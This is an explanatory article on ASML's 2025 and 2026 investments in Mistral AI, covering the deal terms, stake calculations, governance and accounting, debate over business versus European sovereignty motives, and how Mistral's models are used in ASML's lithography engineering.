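# ASML's 2025 investment in Mistral AI and European AI sovereignty

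## The two companies and the terms of the deal

On 9 September 2025 ASML, a Dutch company that builds machines for making computer chips, announced a €1.3 billion investment in Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. ASML received about 11% of Mistral, and the two companies agreed to work together on using Mistral's models in ASML's products and engineering. Many people in Europe saw the deal as a step towards AI that does not depend on American suppliers, while ASML presented it as a business decision. A year later ASML bought more shares.

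### ASML and lithography

ASML is based in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven, and has served chipmakers since 1984. Its main product is the lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern during chipmaking. The machine projects an image of the pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that the chipmaker has coated with a light-sensitive layer. Chemicals then remove part of that layer, and etching carries the pattern into the material underneath. The chipmaker repeats this dozens of times, building one layer on top of another, then cuts the wafer into chips.

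Light with a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best machines of the older generation use 193 nanometres. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses. No other company sells EUV machines. The Decoder, a technology news site, put the price at around $180 million each, and the Dutch site IO+ put it at about $200 million, rising to €400 million for the latest models. TSMC and Intel are among the buyers.

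ASML sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, including 48 EUV machines. Sales were €32.7 billion and net income was €9.6 billion, according to *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's 2025 annual report. Demand for AI chips has since pushed these figures up quickly. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports sales of €11.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and a company forecast of €44 to €45 billion for the year. Net income for the quarter was €4.96 billion, up from €2.92 billion the quarter before, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, but now expects even that to fall short of demand.

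### Mistral and open-weight models

Mistral is much younger and smaller than ASML. Three researchers founded it in Paris in April 2023: Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. Mensch is chief executive, Lample is chief scientist and Lacroix is chief technology officer.

Mistral became known for its open-weight models. A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets in training. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to the models. When a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with powerful enough computers can download the model, run it in-house and adapt it. Mistral's first open-weight release was Mistral 7B. The company also sells proprietary models, computing capacity and a chatbot,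 Vibe, formerly called Le Chat.

Mistral markets itself largely on AI sovereignty, the ability of a state, a bloc or an organisation to use or develop AI without depending on suppliers it cannot control. Mistral mostly applies the idea to individual customers. It offers a "sovereign AI layer", which Techzine, a Dutch trade publication, explained as control over data, models, computing power and production systems. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has a good deal of this control, regardless of the state of its country's AI industry. Sovereignty for Europe as a whole also requires someone in Europe to be able to make the models and supply the computers.

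Asplund, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, estimated Mistral's annual recurring revenue (income from current contracts, scaled up to a year) at $400 million in January 2026. In September, Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters that the company was on track for $1 billion by the end of the year. Mistral then had more than 125 business customers, including Airbus, HSBC and ASML. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, are far larger. Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, put Anthropic's valuation that month at $965 billion, nearly 40 times Mistral's.

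### The agreement of September 2025

The deal combined a collaboration agreement with a purchase of shares. Under the agreement, ASML (2025) and Mistral undertook to "explore the use of AI models across ASML's product portfolio" and in its research, development and operations. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said the partnership went beyond the usual vendor-client relationship. The announcement called the collaboration long-term but contained no end date, price, volume of work or promise of exclusivity. A year later, Techzine's *ASML maintains stake in Mistral with 400 million* described the agreement as one to integrate the models into ASML's production line, which goes further than ASML's more cautious "explore". Mistral (2026) has since listed some first uses, such as searching machine logs for the cause of a fault.

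ASML bought its shares in Mistral's fourth funding round, the Series C. Orrick (2026), the law firm that advises Mistral, lists the earlier three as a seed round of €105 million in June 2023, a Series A of €385 million that December and a Series B of €600 million in June 2024. ASML invested more than the €1.09 billion Mistral had raised in those three rounds combined.

Mistral's Series C raised €1.7 billion at a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, which includes the new money. ASML led the round. The other participants were the investment firm DST Global and six existing shareholders: Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Index Ventures, Lightspeed, the chip designer Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. This list comes from *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) by Caisse des Dépôts, a French state institution that part-owns Bpifrance.

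ASML paid €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion round, or 76%. Dividing its investment by Mistral's valuation of €11.7 billion, which includes the new money, gives a stake of 11.1%. Some press reports valued Mistral at about €10 billion, which excludes the new money. Using that figure gives 13%, which is too high. ASML gave its holding as approximately 11% "on a fully diluted basis", which counts every option and convertible right in Mistral as if it had already become a share. Start-up employees usually hold many such options, and until they use them, ASML owns somewhat more than 11% of the existing shares.

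### The seat on the Strategic Committee

ASML announced that it would also take a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, with "an advisory role in Mistral AI's future strategy and technology decisions". Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, took the seat alongside his existing job. Before the announcement, several outlets, including The Decoder and IO+, had instead reported that ASML would get a seat on Mistral's board.

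The confusion may come partly from French company law. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a type of company that must have a president but can decide almost everything else about its management in its articles of association. It does not need a board of directors, and French start-ups of this type often have a strategic committee where an American start-up would have a board. The committee's powers depend on the articles and the shareholders' agreement.

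ASML described its role as "advisory". On that description, Dassen can hear about plans early, question them and tell Mistral's managers what a large industrial customer needs. He cannot appoint or dismiss those managers, decide what they build or stop them from selling to someone else. ASML can also vote its shares, but 11% is not enough on its own to pass or block a resolution under the usual majorities. Investors in start-ups often negotiate further rights by contract, such as a veto over the sale of the company, but ASML announced none. Nothing in the published terms would let ASML prevent a takeover, which matters more than the size of the investment to anyone who hoped that a European industrial owner would keep Mistral in European hands.

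### What the stake cost and how it enters the accounts

ASML could easily afford the investment. The company reports that it spent €1,302.2 million on Mistral in 2025, or 11.8% of that year's free cash flow of €11,027.3 million (cash from operations minus spending on property, equipment and intangible assets). It also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year. But the sum was large compared with ASML's other investments, at more than four fifths of the €1,573.6 million the company spent on property, plant and equipment in 2025.

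ASML publishes one set of accounts under American rules (US GAAP) and another under the international standards adopted by the EU (EU-IFRS), which treat a minority stake in an unlisted company differently. Under both, the first test is whether the owner has significant influence over the company. If it does, it books its share of the company's profits and losses. An owner with less than 20% is presumed not to have significant influence, although a seat on a governing body can be evidence that it does. The advisory nature of Dassen's role is therefore also relevant to the accounting.

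If the owner lacks significant influence, US GAAP allows it to carry the shares at what it paid, write them down if they lose value, and adjust the figure when the same or similar shares sell at a new price. IFRS requires an estimate of fair value at every reporting date. Changes go through profit or loss unless the owner decided at the start to record them outside it. A new funding round at a higher price can therefore raise the book value of ASML's stake under either system, without ASML receiving any cash.

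### Series D and ASML's present share

On 8 September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion in its Series D at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral called it the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. The South Korean electronics group Samsung led the round. The co-leads were PSG Equity, already a shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund managed by the investment firm EQT.

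Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists all the investors in the round. The new investors were Advent, funds and accounts of BlackRock, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg. ASML and every other investor named in the Series C announcement took part again. The other existing shareholders in the round were Belfius, BNP Paribas, Carmignac, Eurazeo, Headline, Hillspire, Korelya Capital, Phoenix Court's Solar fund and Salesforce Ventures.

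Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026) described the valuation as nearly doubling. Existing shareholders gained less, because the new valuation included the €3 billion just raised. Without that money, Mistral was worth €18 billion, 54% more than the €11.7 billion it was worth after Series C. ASML's first €1.3 billion investment was now worth about €2.0 billion on paper.

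Issuing new shares reduces the stake of any existing shareholder who does not buy some. The Series D investors received 3/21 of Mistral, or 14.3%, and the earlier shares made up the other 85.7%. If ASML had not taken part, its stake would have fallen from 11.1% to 9.5%. To keep 11.1%, it had to buy 11.1% of the round for €0.33 billion.

ASML seems to have paid a little more than that. The regional newspaper *Eindhovens Dagblad* reported €400 million in an article that Drimble's *ASML pompt nog eens 400 miljoen euro in Europese AI-hoop* (2026) lists under 9 September. Techzine repeated the newspaper's figure and added that ASML had kept a stake of roughly 11%. The Dutch news agency ANP used the same figure in November. These reports may all share one source, but the figure fits the arithmetic well.

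| What ASML put into Series D | Share afterwards | Value at €21 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | €2.0 billion |
| €0.33 billion | 11.1% | €2.3 billion |
| €0.40 billion (as reported) | 11.4% | €2.4 billion |

The table assumes that all of the €3 billion went into new shares at one price, that the valuation was exactly €21 billion, and that Mistral issued no other shares or options between the two rounds. The last assumption is the weakest, since companies that are hiring usually grant options. PSG Equity may also have bought new shares between the rounds, because it counted as an existing investor in Series D but is not named in the Series C announcement. If ASML's holding had fallen to 10.7% by the summer of 2026, investing €400 million would have brought it back to almost exactly 11.1%. ASML has therefore invested about €1.7 billion in total and now holds around 11% of Mistral.

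ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, according to Techzine, and very probably still is. Nieuws.nl's *Mistral AI nu 21 miljard waard na 3 mrd investering* (2026), drawing on ANP, reported that Samsung put the most into Series D, but neither Samsung nor Mistral disclosed the amount. Samsung was a first-time investor, so it would have needed to put in €2.4 billion of the €3 billion to match ASML's 11.4% share. After ASML's own €0.4 billion, that would have left an implausibly small €0.2 billion for 21 other investors, including two co-leads. An existing shareholder could have overtaken ASML only by buying more shares than ASML did, and PSG Equity, as a co-lead, is the most likely to have tried.

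On 19 November 2026 another investor, Deutsche Telekom, announced a €100 million investment in Mistral through its subsidiary T.Capital Tech Fund, according to Nieuws.nl's *Deutsche Telekom investeert 100 miljoen in AI-bedrijf Mistral* (2026). At the Series D price this buys just under 0.5% of the company and would lower ASML's share by about 0.05 percentage points. Deutsche Telekom called the investment a first step towards a strategic partnership, in which it and Mistral plan to offer AI services to businesses and public bodies in Germany.

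## Why ASML bought a stake: business or sovereignty

Deutsche Telekom plans to sell Mistral's services to its own customers, but ASML sells machines to chipmakers, so its reasons for investing were less obvious. People began guessing why as soon as Reuters reported the plan on Sunday 7 September 2025. Some pointed to geopolitics, while others noted that ASML's CEO, Christophe Fouquet, is French, like Mistral's founders. That Wednesday, Fouquet told the Dutch business daily *Het Financieele Dagblad* that "sovereignty has never been the goal" (*ASML CEO*).

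### Fouquet's argument

Fouquet started from the data that ASML's machines produce, about one terabyte per machine per day. He said ASML's existing software limited what the company could do with the data and how quickly it could adjust a machine, and that AI was the next step. He and Mensch had met at an AI summit in Paris earlier that year and decided to work together. His argument for choosing Mistral and buying part of it went like this:

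1. In the long run all AI models will be similar, so what matters is how a company uses them, and that it does so in a well-protected environment.
2. ASML will never allow its own data or its customers' data to leave the company.
3. ASML therefore needs a partner that will adapt its model to ASML's needs. Mistral was willing, and this is how it makes its living anyway.
4. The work will make Mistral more valuable, and as a shareholder ASML can benefit from that.

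Fouquet said ASML would be happy if the deal also made Europe more independent. He told the Financial Times that ASML did not "pick Mistral because they're European" and called sovereignty an "additional benefit", as quoted in *The Mistral deal* (van Gerven, 2025), an editorial in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips. Mensch called the shared European origin "the cherry on the cake", according to Gulf Times' *Mistral emerges as last best hope for Europe AI contender*.

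If models do become alike, a company that makes them would be an odd investment. Customers could easily switch between developers, and competition would push prices down. Fouquet's prediction is a better reason to use Mistral's models than to invest in the company, because it would then matter little that OpenAI or Anthropic had stronger ones. It supports the investment only if Mistral can earn its money from fitting models to a customer's machines and data, which is harder to copy. Investors do not seem to expect developers to become equals. A year later they still valued Anthropic far above Mistral, though some of that gap reflects Anthropic's much larger sales.

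Dassen gave a different reason in October 2025, in a video interview that ASML (2025) published with its quarterly results. He praised Mistral's focus on business customers and the quality of its language model, particularly for writing software. ASML's machines contain a lot of software, and he expected software to matter more as the machines become faster and more precise. But quality is a reason to choose Mistral only while models differ, and Mistral had strong competition in coding. FD described Anthropic's Claude as popular among programmers. Neither Fouquet nor Dassen explained how their reasons fit together, but perhaps Fouquet was thinking of the 2030s and Dassen of the next few years.

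The rule about data is easier to accept. Data from a machine in a chip factory can reveal how the chipmaker runs its production, and many of ASML's customers compete with each other. The rule excludes any AI service that runs only on the developer's own servers, but not open-weight models from other developers, such as the two OpenAI had released in August 2025. But ASML would have had to adapt a downloaded model itself or hire someone else to do it, so the argument depends mostly on Mistral's willingness to do this work. Fouquet did not tell FD whether ASML had asked any other developer.

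Keeping models and data in-house is also a form of AI sovereignty, the kind that Mistral sells to individual companies. Fouquet plainly wanted that for ASML, but he denied that ASML had set out to secure AI sovereignty for Europe.

### Why shares as well as a contract

ASML did not need to buy shares in Mistral to use its AI, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies argued in a commentary quoted by FD. They wrote that thousands of large companies use AI in product development without investing in the developers. Airbus and HSBC use Mistral's models, and neither appears among the investors in its 2025 and 2026 funding rounds. A contract can oblige a supplier to install its models on the customer's computers, keep the customer's secrets and assign engineers to the work for years. Jefferies concluded that the investment came "primarily from geopolitical motives". Other analysts were also more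 interested in the political message than in the engineering, and thought the practical benefits remained to be seen, according to Reuters' *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up* (2025).

A simple calculation supports the first half of Jefferies' argument. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. If Mistral's models made that work 3% cheaper, ASML would save about €140 million a year, whether or not it owned shares in Mistral. The shares earn ASML money only if Mistral becomes more valuable. Even then, ASML's 11.1% stake gives it only about €11 million of every €100 million that the collaboration adds to Mistral's value.

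The second half of the argument is weaker. ASML could have done without the shares, but it may still have had a commercial rather than geopolitical reason to buy them, such as keeping its supplier in business. Mistral was two years old, and FD noted that OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest round alone and Anthropic $13 billion. About 95% of the machines ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use, according to the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report. A company that plans to build someone else's models into machines that last this long has good reason to want that supplier around in ten years. If Mistral failed, the models already on ASML's computers would keep running, but nobody at Mistral would improve them. ASML said in its announcement that the money was meant to support Mistral's development, though it is unknown whether Mistral would have struggled to raise it elsewhere.

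ASML's own replies mostly explain why it needed an outside partner, which Jefferies had not disputed. In *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, Dassen wrote that ASML "cannot reap the benefits of AI" without working with other companies, and that Mistral's model plays "a pivotal role" in developing ASML's systems because it helps with coding. He came closer to an answer in the October video, where he said that ASML had led the funding round "to underscore" the partnership and to get closer to the AI world. On this account, ASML bought the shares partly to signal commitment and partly to learn. Knowing early what AI developers want could be useful to ASML, since AI chips now drive much of the demand for its machines, but €1.3 billion is a lot to pay for that information.

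Wouter Huygen, who runs the AI consultancy Rewire, told FD that ASML was known for taking its internal technology development very far. He thought the company wanted access to a strategic technology and influence over how it develops, with European sovereignty as a second benefit. In the University of Groningen's *ASML takes a share in Mistral*, Ming Cao, a professor of networks and robotics, expected AI to help ASML find the best machine settings and manage its many suppliers. He also saw "a clear geopolitical reason" for the investment.

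How much influence ASML bought is debatable. It received 11% of the shares and an advisory seat, which do not provide the "control over the AI layer" that IO+'s *Why ASML is investing $1.5B in Mistral* (2025) described before the companies had confirmed the terms. Still, Mistral's managers are likely to listen to ASML because it is both their largest shareholder and an important customer. IO+ also found it inconceivable that ASML had not discussed the deal with the European Commission beforehand, but offered no evidence of such talks. It said Fouquet's nationality probably made the deal easier, but found no evidence that it had been decisive.

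Van Gerven questioned the distinction between business and politics, arguing that giving European autonomy "a leg-up" is good business in the present climate. This might apply to ASML. The Dutch government, under American pressure, already bars it from selling EUV machines to China. If ASML's engineers came to depend on an American AI company, the US government would have another means of pressure. That would be a commercial reason to prefer a European supplier, but Fouquet did not give it to FD, and it is hard to reconcile with his remark that ASML did not choose Mistral for being European.

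Huygen's reading seems the most likely. The reasons Fouquet and Dassen gave are enough to explain the collaboration, but they explain the share purchase less well. A wish to see a European developer survive would help explain the purchase, though nobody outside ASML can say how much it influenced the decision.

### ASML's earlier stakes

ASML has often bought companies or stakes in them. *ASML's Mistral AI investment strategy* (Hutcheson, 2025), written for the research firm TechInsights, lists these deals. The table shows the main ones.

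| Year | Company | Main product | What ASML bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | SVG | Lithography machines | Whole company | $1.6 billion |
| 2006 | Brion | Software for correcting chip patterns before printing | Whole company | $270 million |
| 2012 | Cymer | Light sources | Whole company | €1.95 billion |
| 2016 | Hermes Microvision | Inspection with electron beams | Whole company | NT$100 billion |
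| 2017 | Carl Zeiss SMT | Lenses and mirrors | 24.9% | €1 billion |
| 2023 | Smart Photonics | Chips that work with light | Part of a €100 million funding round | Not listed |
| 2025 | Mistral | AI models | About 11% | €1.3 billion |

FD saw the stake as a break from ASML's earlier investments, because Zeiss and Smart Photonics were suppliers or potential customers of ASML and Mistral was neither. The collaboration agreement has since made Mistral a supplier of sorts, but it was not part of ASML's supply chain when the two companies began talking.

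Hutcheson thought Mistral did fit. Brion's software predicts how a pattern will print, and Hermes Microvision's machines inspect the wafer for defects, so both work with images. He argued that the next step for both was AI that handles pictures as well as text, along with models that generate images. He described these image generators as modern versions of what Brion had pioneered. Mistral would then improve products that ASML already owned. He called it "simplistic" to read the deal as a national security move for the EU. His case depends on image models, while Dassen talked mostly about coding, but the two are compatible, since ASML (2025) told investors that the partnership would let it put AI into its entire range of products.

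At ASML's shareholder meeting in April 2026, Fouquet said the partnership with Mistral was meant to bring AI quickly into ASML's operations and products. He called it "comparable in strategic intent" to the partnership with Zeiss, according to ASML's draft report of the meeting (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his prediction that AI models will become alike. Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV machines, and ASML cannot buy them anywhere else. If AI models are interchangeable, ASML could replace Mistral. The two partnerships become similar only if, after years of joint work, Mistral's engineers know things about ASML's machines that no other AI company knows.

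A closer precedent may be the 2012 deal in which ASML was the supplier. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML and helped pay to develop EUV, which was years late and which all three needed. Large industrial companies sometimes buy into a supplier whose technology is unfinished, and they can do so without considering sovereignty.

The earlier deals can also support the political reading. *ASML partners with Mistral AI* (van Gerven, 2025) describes ASML's investment in Smart Photonics, made with the chipmaker NXP and the manufacturer VDL, as an earlier attempt to bolster European tech sovereignty. Smart Photonics is in Eindhoven, near ASML, and its entire funding round was less than a tenth of what ASML paid for its stake in Mistral.

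### Customers outside Europe

Fouquet had good reason to deny a political motive even if he had one. ASML makes about 1% of its sales in Europe and about 80% in Asia, according to the June 2026 Financial Times interview *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies*. Three months later, DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reported that ASML had sold nothing in Europe that year. ASML sells to the American chipmaker Intel, China's SMIC, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's SK Hynix, and FD noted that the company always stays neutral between Washington, Beijing and Brussels.

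The sales at risk are far larger than the investment. In April 2026 Dassen expected China to account for about 20% of the year's sales. On ASML's lowest forecast for 2026, €34 billion, that would be €6.8 billion, about five times what ASML first paid for its Mistral shares. IO+ warned in 2025 that the American or Chinese government might see the investment as hostile and respond, and that customers might grow suspicious if ASML owned part of an AI company that worked with their competitors. ASML's annual report listed technological sovereignty and export controls among the causes of the uncertainty that had made some customers cautious about spending. A chief executive who has to reassure those customers has reason not to present his company's largest outside investment as a sovereignty project.

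ASML's shareholders gave Fouquet another reason to present the investment as a business decision. Dassen told them in April 2026 that ASML first uses its cash for the business and returns what it does not need through dividends and share buybacks. Under that policy, €1.3 billion for Mistral needed a business justification. Fouquet's denial is therefore weak evidence about his motives, because he would probably have said much the same whatever they were. European politicians and technology investors who praised the deal as a step towards sovereignty also had their own reasons to see it that way.

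### What ASML said in 2026

ASML became more openly European within months. At the April meeting, Fouquet spoke of a growing responsibility to talk to governments and the European Commission about strengthening European industry. On 5 May, he, Mensch and the chief executives of Airbus, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an opinion piece in FD and other newspapers across eight countries.

The English text, which ASML (2026) put on its website, is about sovereignty from the first paragraph. The seven executives described their companies as the core of the industries that Europe's technological sovereignty depends on. They wrote that long-term sovereignty requires Europeans to "fiercely support and scale homegrown European innovation". The executives asked for simpler digital rules, easier mergers, more private capital, public support for large projects and a regular forum with political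 leaders. Most large companies would welcome these measures whatever they thought about sovereignty.

The piece shows that ASML's neutrality has limits. By May 2026 Fouquet was willing to argue publicly for European sovereignty alongside the head of Mistral, and he apparently did not think ASML would lose its customers in Asia or America as a result. This makes it more plausible that he also cared about sovereignty in 2025.

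The seven companies' joint text cannot show why ASML bought the shares eight months earlier. All seven agreed on the wording, so it reveals little about any one company's priorities. By then ASML was also a Mistral shareholder and stood to gain if European customers and governments bought from European AI companies. The investment may have made ASML a keener advocate of sovereignty, rather than support for sovereignty leading it to invest.

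In the June interview, Fouquet told the Financial Times that ASML was looking for more investments inside and outside its usual supply chain. He said they would be good "first for the company, for people and ultimately for Europe". He still listed Europe last, but he now gave it as a reason for investing, whereas in 2025 he had called it only a side effect.

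## What Mistral's models do in ASML's engineering

Fouquet's business case depends on ASML being able to use Mistral's models without exposing its data, and on the models making its machines or engineers better. By June 2026 ASML had tested the models in several areas but had given figures only for fault diagnosis.

### Running a model inside the company

ASML can keep its data in-house by running a model on its own servers. But a general model is of limited use to its engineers because it was not trained on ASML's internal code and manuals. The simplest remedy is retrieval, in which software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to each question, without changing the model's weights.

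Other methods change the model itself. In fine-tuning, engineers train it further on examples of good answers. A cheaper version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million in all, LoRA might train one table of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, multiply them and add the result to the original. The two smaller tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original total. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to produce more of what scores well, such as code that passes its tests. The most expensive method is continued pre-training, in which the model goes on learning to predict the next word, using large amounts of the company's own text.

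Mistral sells these kinds of training in a product called Forge, and ASML was one of its early partners, according to VentureBeat (2026). eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* noted that many companies still rely on general models adapted through fine-tuning or retrieval. ASML has gone beyond retrieval, because *Our business strategy*, which accompanies its 2025 annual report, describes customised software tools from the Mistral partnership that were trained with ASML's source code and documentation. It does not name the training method.

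ASML also has to trust the place where the training happens, because its data must be there too. On its *Manufacturing* page, Mistral promises manufacturers that they can build AI on their data "without any of it leaving the environment you control". Customers can run the finished model on their own computers, in a private cloud or on Mistral's machines, according to Mistral's *Forge* page. ASML has not published which of these it uses.

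Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that in August 2026 ASML was one of five organisations that bought multi-year rights to computing capacity Mistral had not yet built. If ASML uses that capacity for sensitive engineering work, Fouquet's rule that data never leaves the company will have to mean that ASML controls the data, wherever the computers are. Keeping everything in-house would still leave some risk, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. A model trained on one chipmaker's records could reveal them to a competitor's engineers unless ASML prevents those engineers from using it.

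### Correcting the pattern before printing

Optical proximity correction (OPC) changes the pattern on the mask, the master copy that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer, so that the printed result comes out closer to the design. Chipmakers need it because they print features near the limit of what the optics can resolve:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k1 is a factor that depends on the rest of the process. ASML's widely used EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33. With a k1 of 0.3, the smallest feature is 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nanometres. ASML's newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the smallest feature to about 7 nanometres.

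Light spreads out when it meets a fine pattern, and the finest details spread it at the widest angles. Some of that light misses the optics, so the details it carried never reach the wafer. Square corners print round, lines come out too short, and a line's width depends on its neighbours. Chemical effects in the light-sensitive layer distort the pattern further. ASML compares the problem to drawing a fine line with a broad watercolour brush.

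OPC software typically corrects the mask in a loop:

1. It divides the outline of every shape into short segments.
2. It simulates how the mask will print.
3. It measures how far each printed edge lies from where the designer wanted it.
4. It moves the segments to reduce the error, then simulates the print again.

Suppose a line prints 4 nanometres too short. The software lengthens it by 4 nanometres, but the printed line grows by only 2.5, so it needs another correction. The longer line also changes the light that falls on its neighbours, so their edges have to move too. The software repeats these corrections until the remaining errors are acceptable. Since a single layer of an advanced chip can contain billions of edges, this takes a lot of computing.

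ASML has used AI to speed up these calculations for more than ten years. According to ASML (2026), its work with Mistral aims to produce better recipes, the sets of instructions that govern the correction, in less time. In January 2026 ASML completed what it called early validation of its first generative AI capability with a customer.

ASML did not describe how this capability works. A recipe resembles computer code, so a language model may draft or adjust it while conventional software still moves the edges. That would be a sensible use of generative AI, because engineers can simulate the result and reject a bad recipe before anyone makes a mask. ASML has not named the customer or said how much time the tool saved. "Early validation" could mean anything from a clear improvement to a demonstration that the tool ran on a real chip design.

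### Inspecting wafers with electrons

Chipmakers also have to check what they printed. An electron-beam inspection machine can show very small defects on a wafer, but it is slow. Suppose each pixel is 5 nanometres wide and the machine records 100 million pixels a second. One square millimetre would take nearly seven minutes, and a whole 300-millimetre wafer almost eleven months. ASML's first inspection machine with 25 beams has ten times the throughput of its single-beam machines, but in this example it would still need about a month per wafer, so chipmakers can inspect only samples at this level of detail.

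Scanning faster makes the image noisier. The brightness of a pixel depends on how many electrons the detector counts, and that count varies randomly. The noise relative to the signal falls only with the square root of the count, so halving it takes four times as long on each pixel.

ASML uses AI to clean up the images and to choose where and how to inspect. If a model could make an image taken with a quarter of the electrons as useful as a full one, the scanning itself would take a quarter of the time. ASML reports that AI allows higher throughput at the same accuracy and says it is working on this with Mistral, but it gives no figures for speed or missed defects. Missed defects matter because software that removes noise can also remove a small, unusual flaw. ASML's inspection machines already use machine learning to find defects and select samples, so it is unclear how much Mistral's models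 add. Hutcheson's theory that ASML wanted Mistral for its image models fits this project best.

### Finding faults in machines

When a lithography machine breaks down, ASML's engineers at the chip factory work on it while a colleague studies its data remotely. Local teams solve about 95% of problems, according to ASML. Each machine produces about one terabyte of data a day, according to Fouquet. As plain text, that would be roughly 250 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which is far too much for an engineer to read or for a language model to process at once.

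Much of the data probably consists of sensor readings. ASML also describes using AI to find the likely cause of a fault from error logs and service records, which include text written by engineers. In early pilots with Mistral, the software identified "certain sub-system errors more than 70% faster" and was as accurate as ASML's engineers.

An ASML representative gave a much higher figure in a video at Mistral's AI Now Summit in May 2026, describing a tool for field engineers that was "120 times faster with a similar accuracy", VentureBeat reported. A task done 120 times faster takes over 99% less time, so "more than 70%" would be an odd way to describe it. The two figures probably measure different things, such as one search through the logs and the whole diagnosis, but ASML has not explained the difference. The lower figure is safer to rely on because ASML published it in writing two weeks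 later.

Cutting diagnosis time by a large percentage shortens the whole outage by a much smaller one, because engineers still have to get the part, replace it and test the machine. In a hypothetical ten-hour outage with four hours of diagnosis, cutting diagnosis time by 70% would shorten the outage to 7.2 hours, a reduction of 28%. If diagnosis were 120 times faster, it would take two minutes, but the outage would still last just over six hours. "70% faster" can also mean 1.7 times the speed, in which case the outage would shorten by only about 16%.

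The word "certain" also limits the claim. If the tool worked only for faults that cause a quarter of all downtime, a 28% improvement on those would reduce total downtime by 7%. Rare faults have long been difficult. ASML's Martijn van Veelen told Bits&Chips (2024) that data science handled the frequent and mostly trivial problems, but not the many rare cases that were "similar but not the same". A language model might do better with these, because it can compare engineers' descriptions of old faults even when they use different words. ASML has not said whether the pilots included rare faults. It says that diagnosing newer and more complex machines, including EUV, still relies heavily on people.

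ASML has not published how many faults it tested, which parts of the machine they affected, how long engineers normally took or how it judged accuracy. A wrong diagnosis can waste more time than a quick one saves, so it would help to know how often the software and the engineers were each wrong. ASML also has not reported that any customer produced more wafers because of the tool. Neither company seems to have published any results since June 2026. Mistral's undated *Manufacturing* page repeats the figure as "identifying sub-system errors 70% faster", but omits that it came from early pilots on certain errors.

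### Software and documentation

In April 2026 Mistral listed software reliability among ASML's first uses of its models. An AI agent, a model that can carry out several steps and use other software, checks code for defects before they cause trouble. An ASML speaker at the May summit called the agents "an always-on code reviewer". A model trained on ASML's own source code suits this work because a change that looks correct by itself can still break something elsewhere in the machine's software.

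ASML has given AI coding tools to thousands of developers and reports "significant productivity gains", but it does not quantify the gains or say how many of the tools come from Mistral. It also has not published the most useful measures for the code reviewer, which would be how many real defects the tool catches and how many false alarms developers have to check.

Mistral also listed automating technical product documentation. The models presumably draft text from engineering material for staff to check, though neither company has described the process or reported how much time it saves. According to Techzine, ASML's tests in May focused on service technicians and software development, so documentation may be a smaller project.

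### Designing parts with physics models

The newest part of the collaboration uses AI models that simulate physics, rather than language models. In May 2026 Mistral bought Emmi AI, a company that develops AI for physics simulation, and launched Mistral for Industrial Engineering. A conventional simulation divides an object into millions of small pieces and solves equations for each, which can take hours or weeks per design. A surrogate model learns from the results of many such simulations, then predicts the outcome for a new design in seconds, according to Mistral (2026). Engineers can use it to sort through many designs and then check the best ones with a conventional simulation. That check is important because a surrogate may be wrong about a design unlike those it was trained on.

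Mistral announced in *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) that ASML "has started working with us" on surrogate models, the design of high-performance parts and control loops. A control loop measures what a machine is doing and adjusts it continuously. This matches an ambition Fouquet described in Antwerp, to adjust thousands of machine parameters as conditions change (Vels, 2026, *ASML sees AI influencing every stage*). Mistral announced no results from this work.

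ASML was already using surrogates before Mistral bought Emmi. ASML says they could cut one fluid simulation for a component of the EUV light source from 24 hours to seconds. It also reports that AI has helped its engineers explore more than 12,000 designs, though it does not say what was being designed. Surrogates are attractive because 12,000 simulations at 24 hours each would take one computer almost 33 years. ASML does not credit Mistral with either achievement.

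| Area | What ASML or Mistral credits to their joint work | What ASML reports about its AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Mask correction | Work on better recipes, early validation with a customer | Faster calculations for more than ten years |
| Inspection | Joint work, no figures | Higher throughput, better defect detection |
| Fault diagnosis | Certain errors found more than 70% faster | Predictive maintenance, chatbots for searching manuals |
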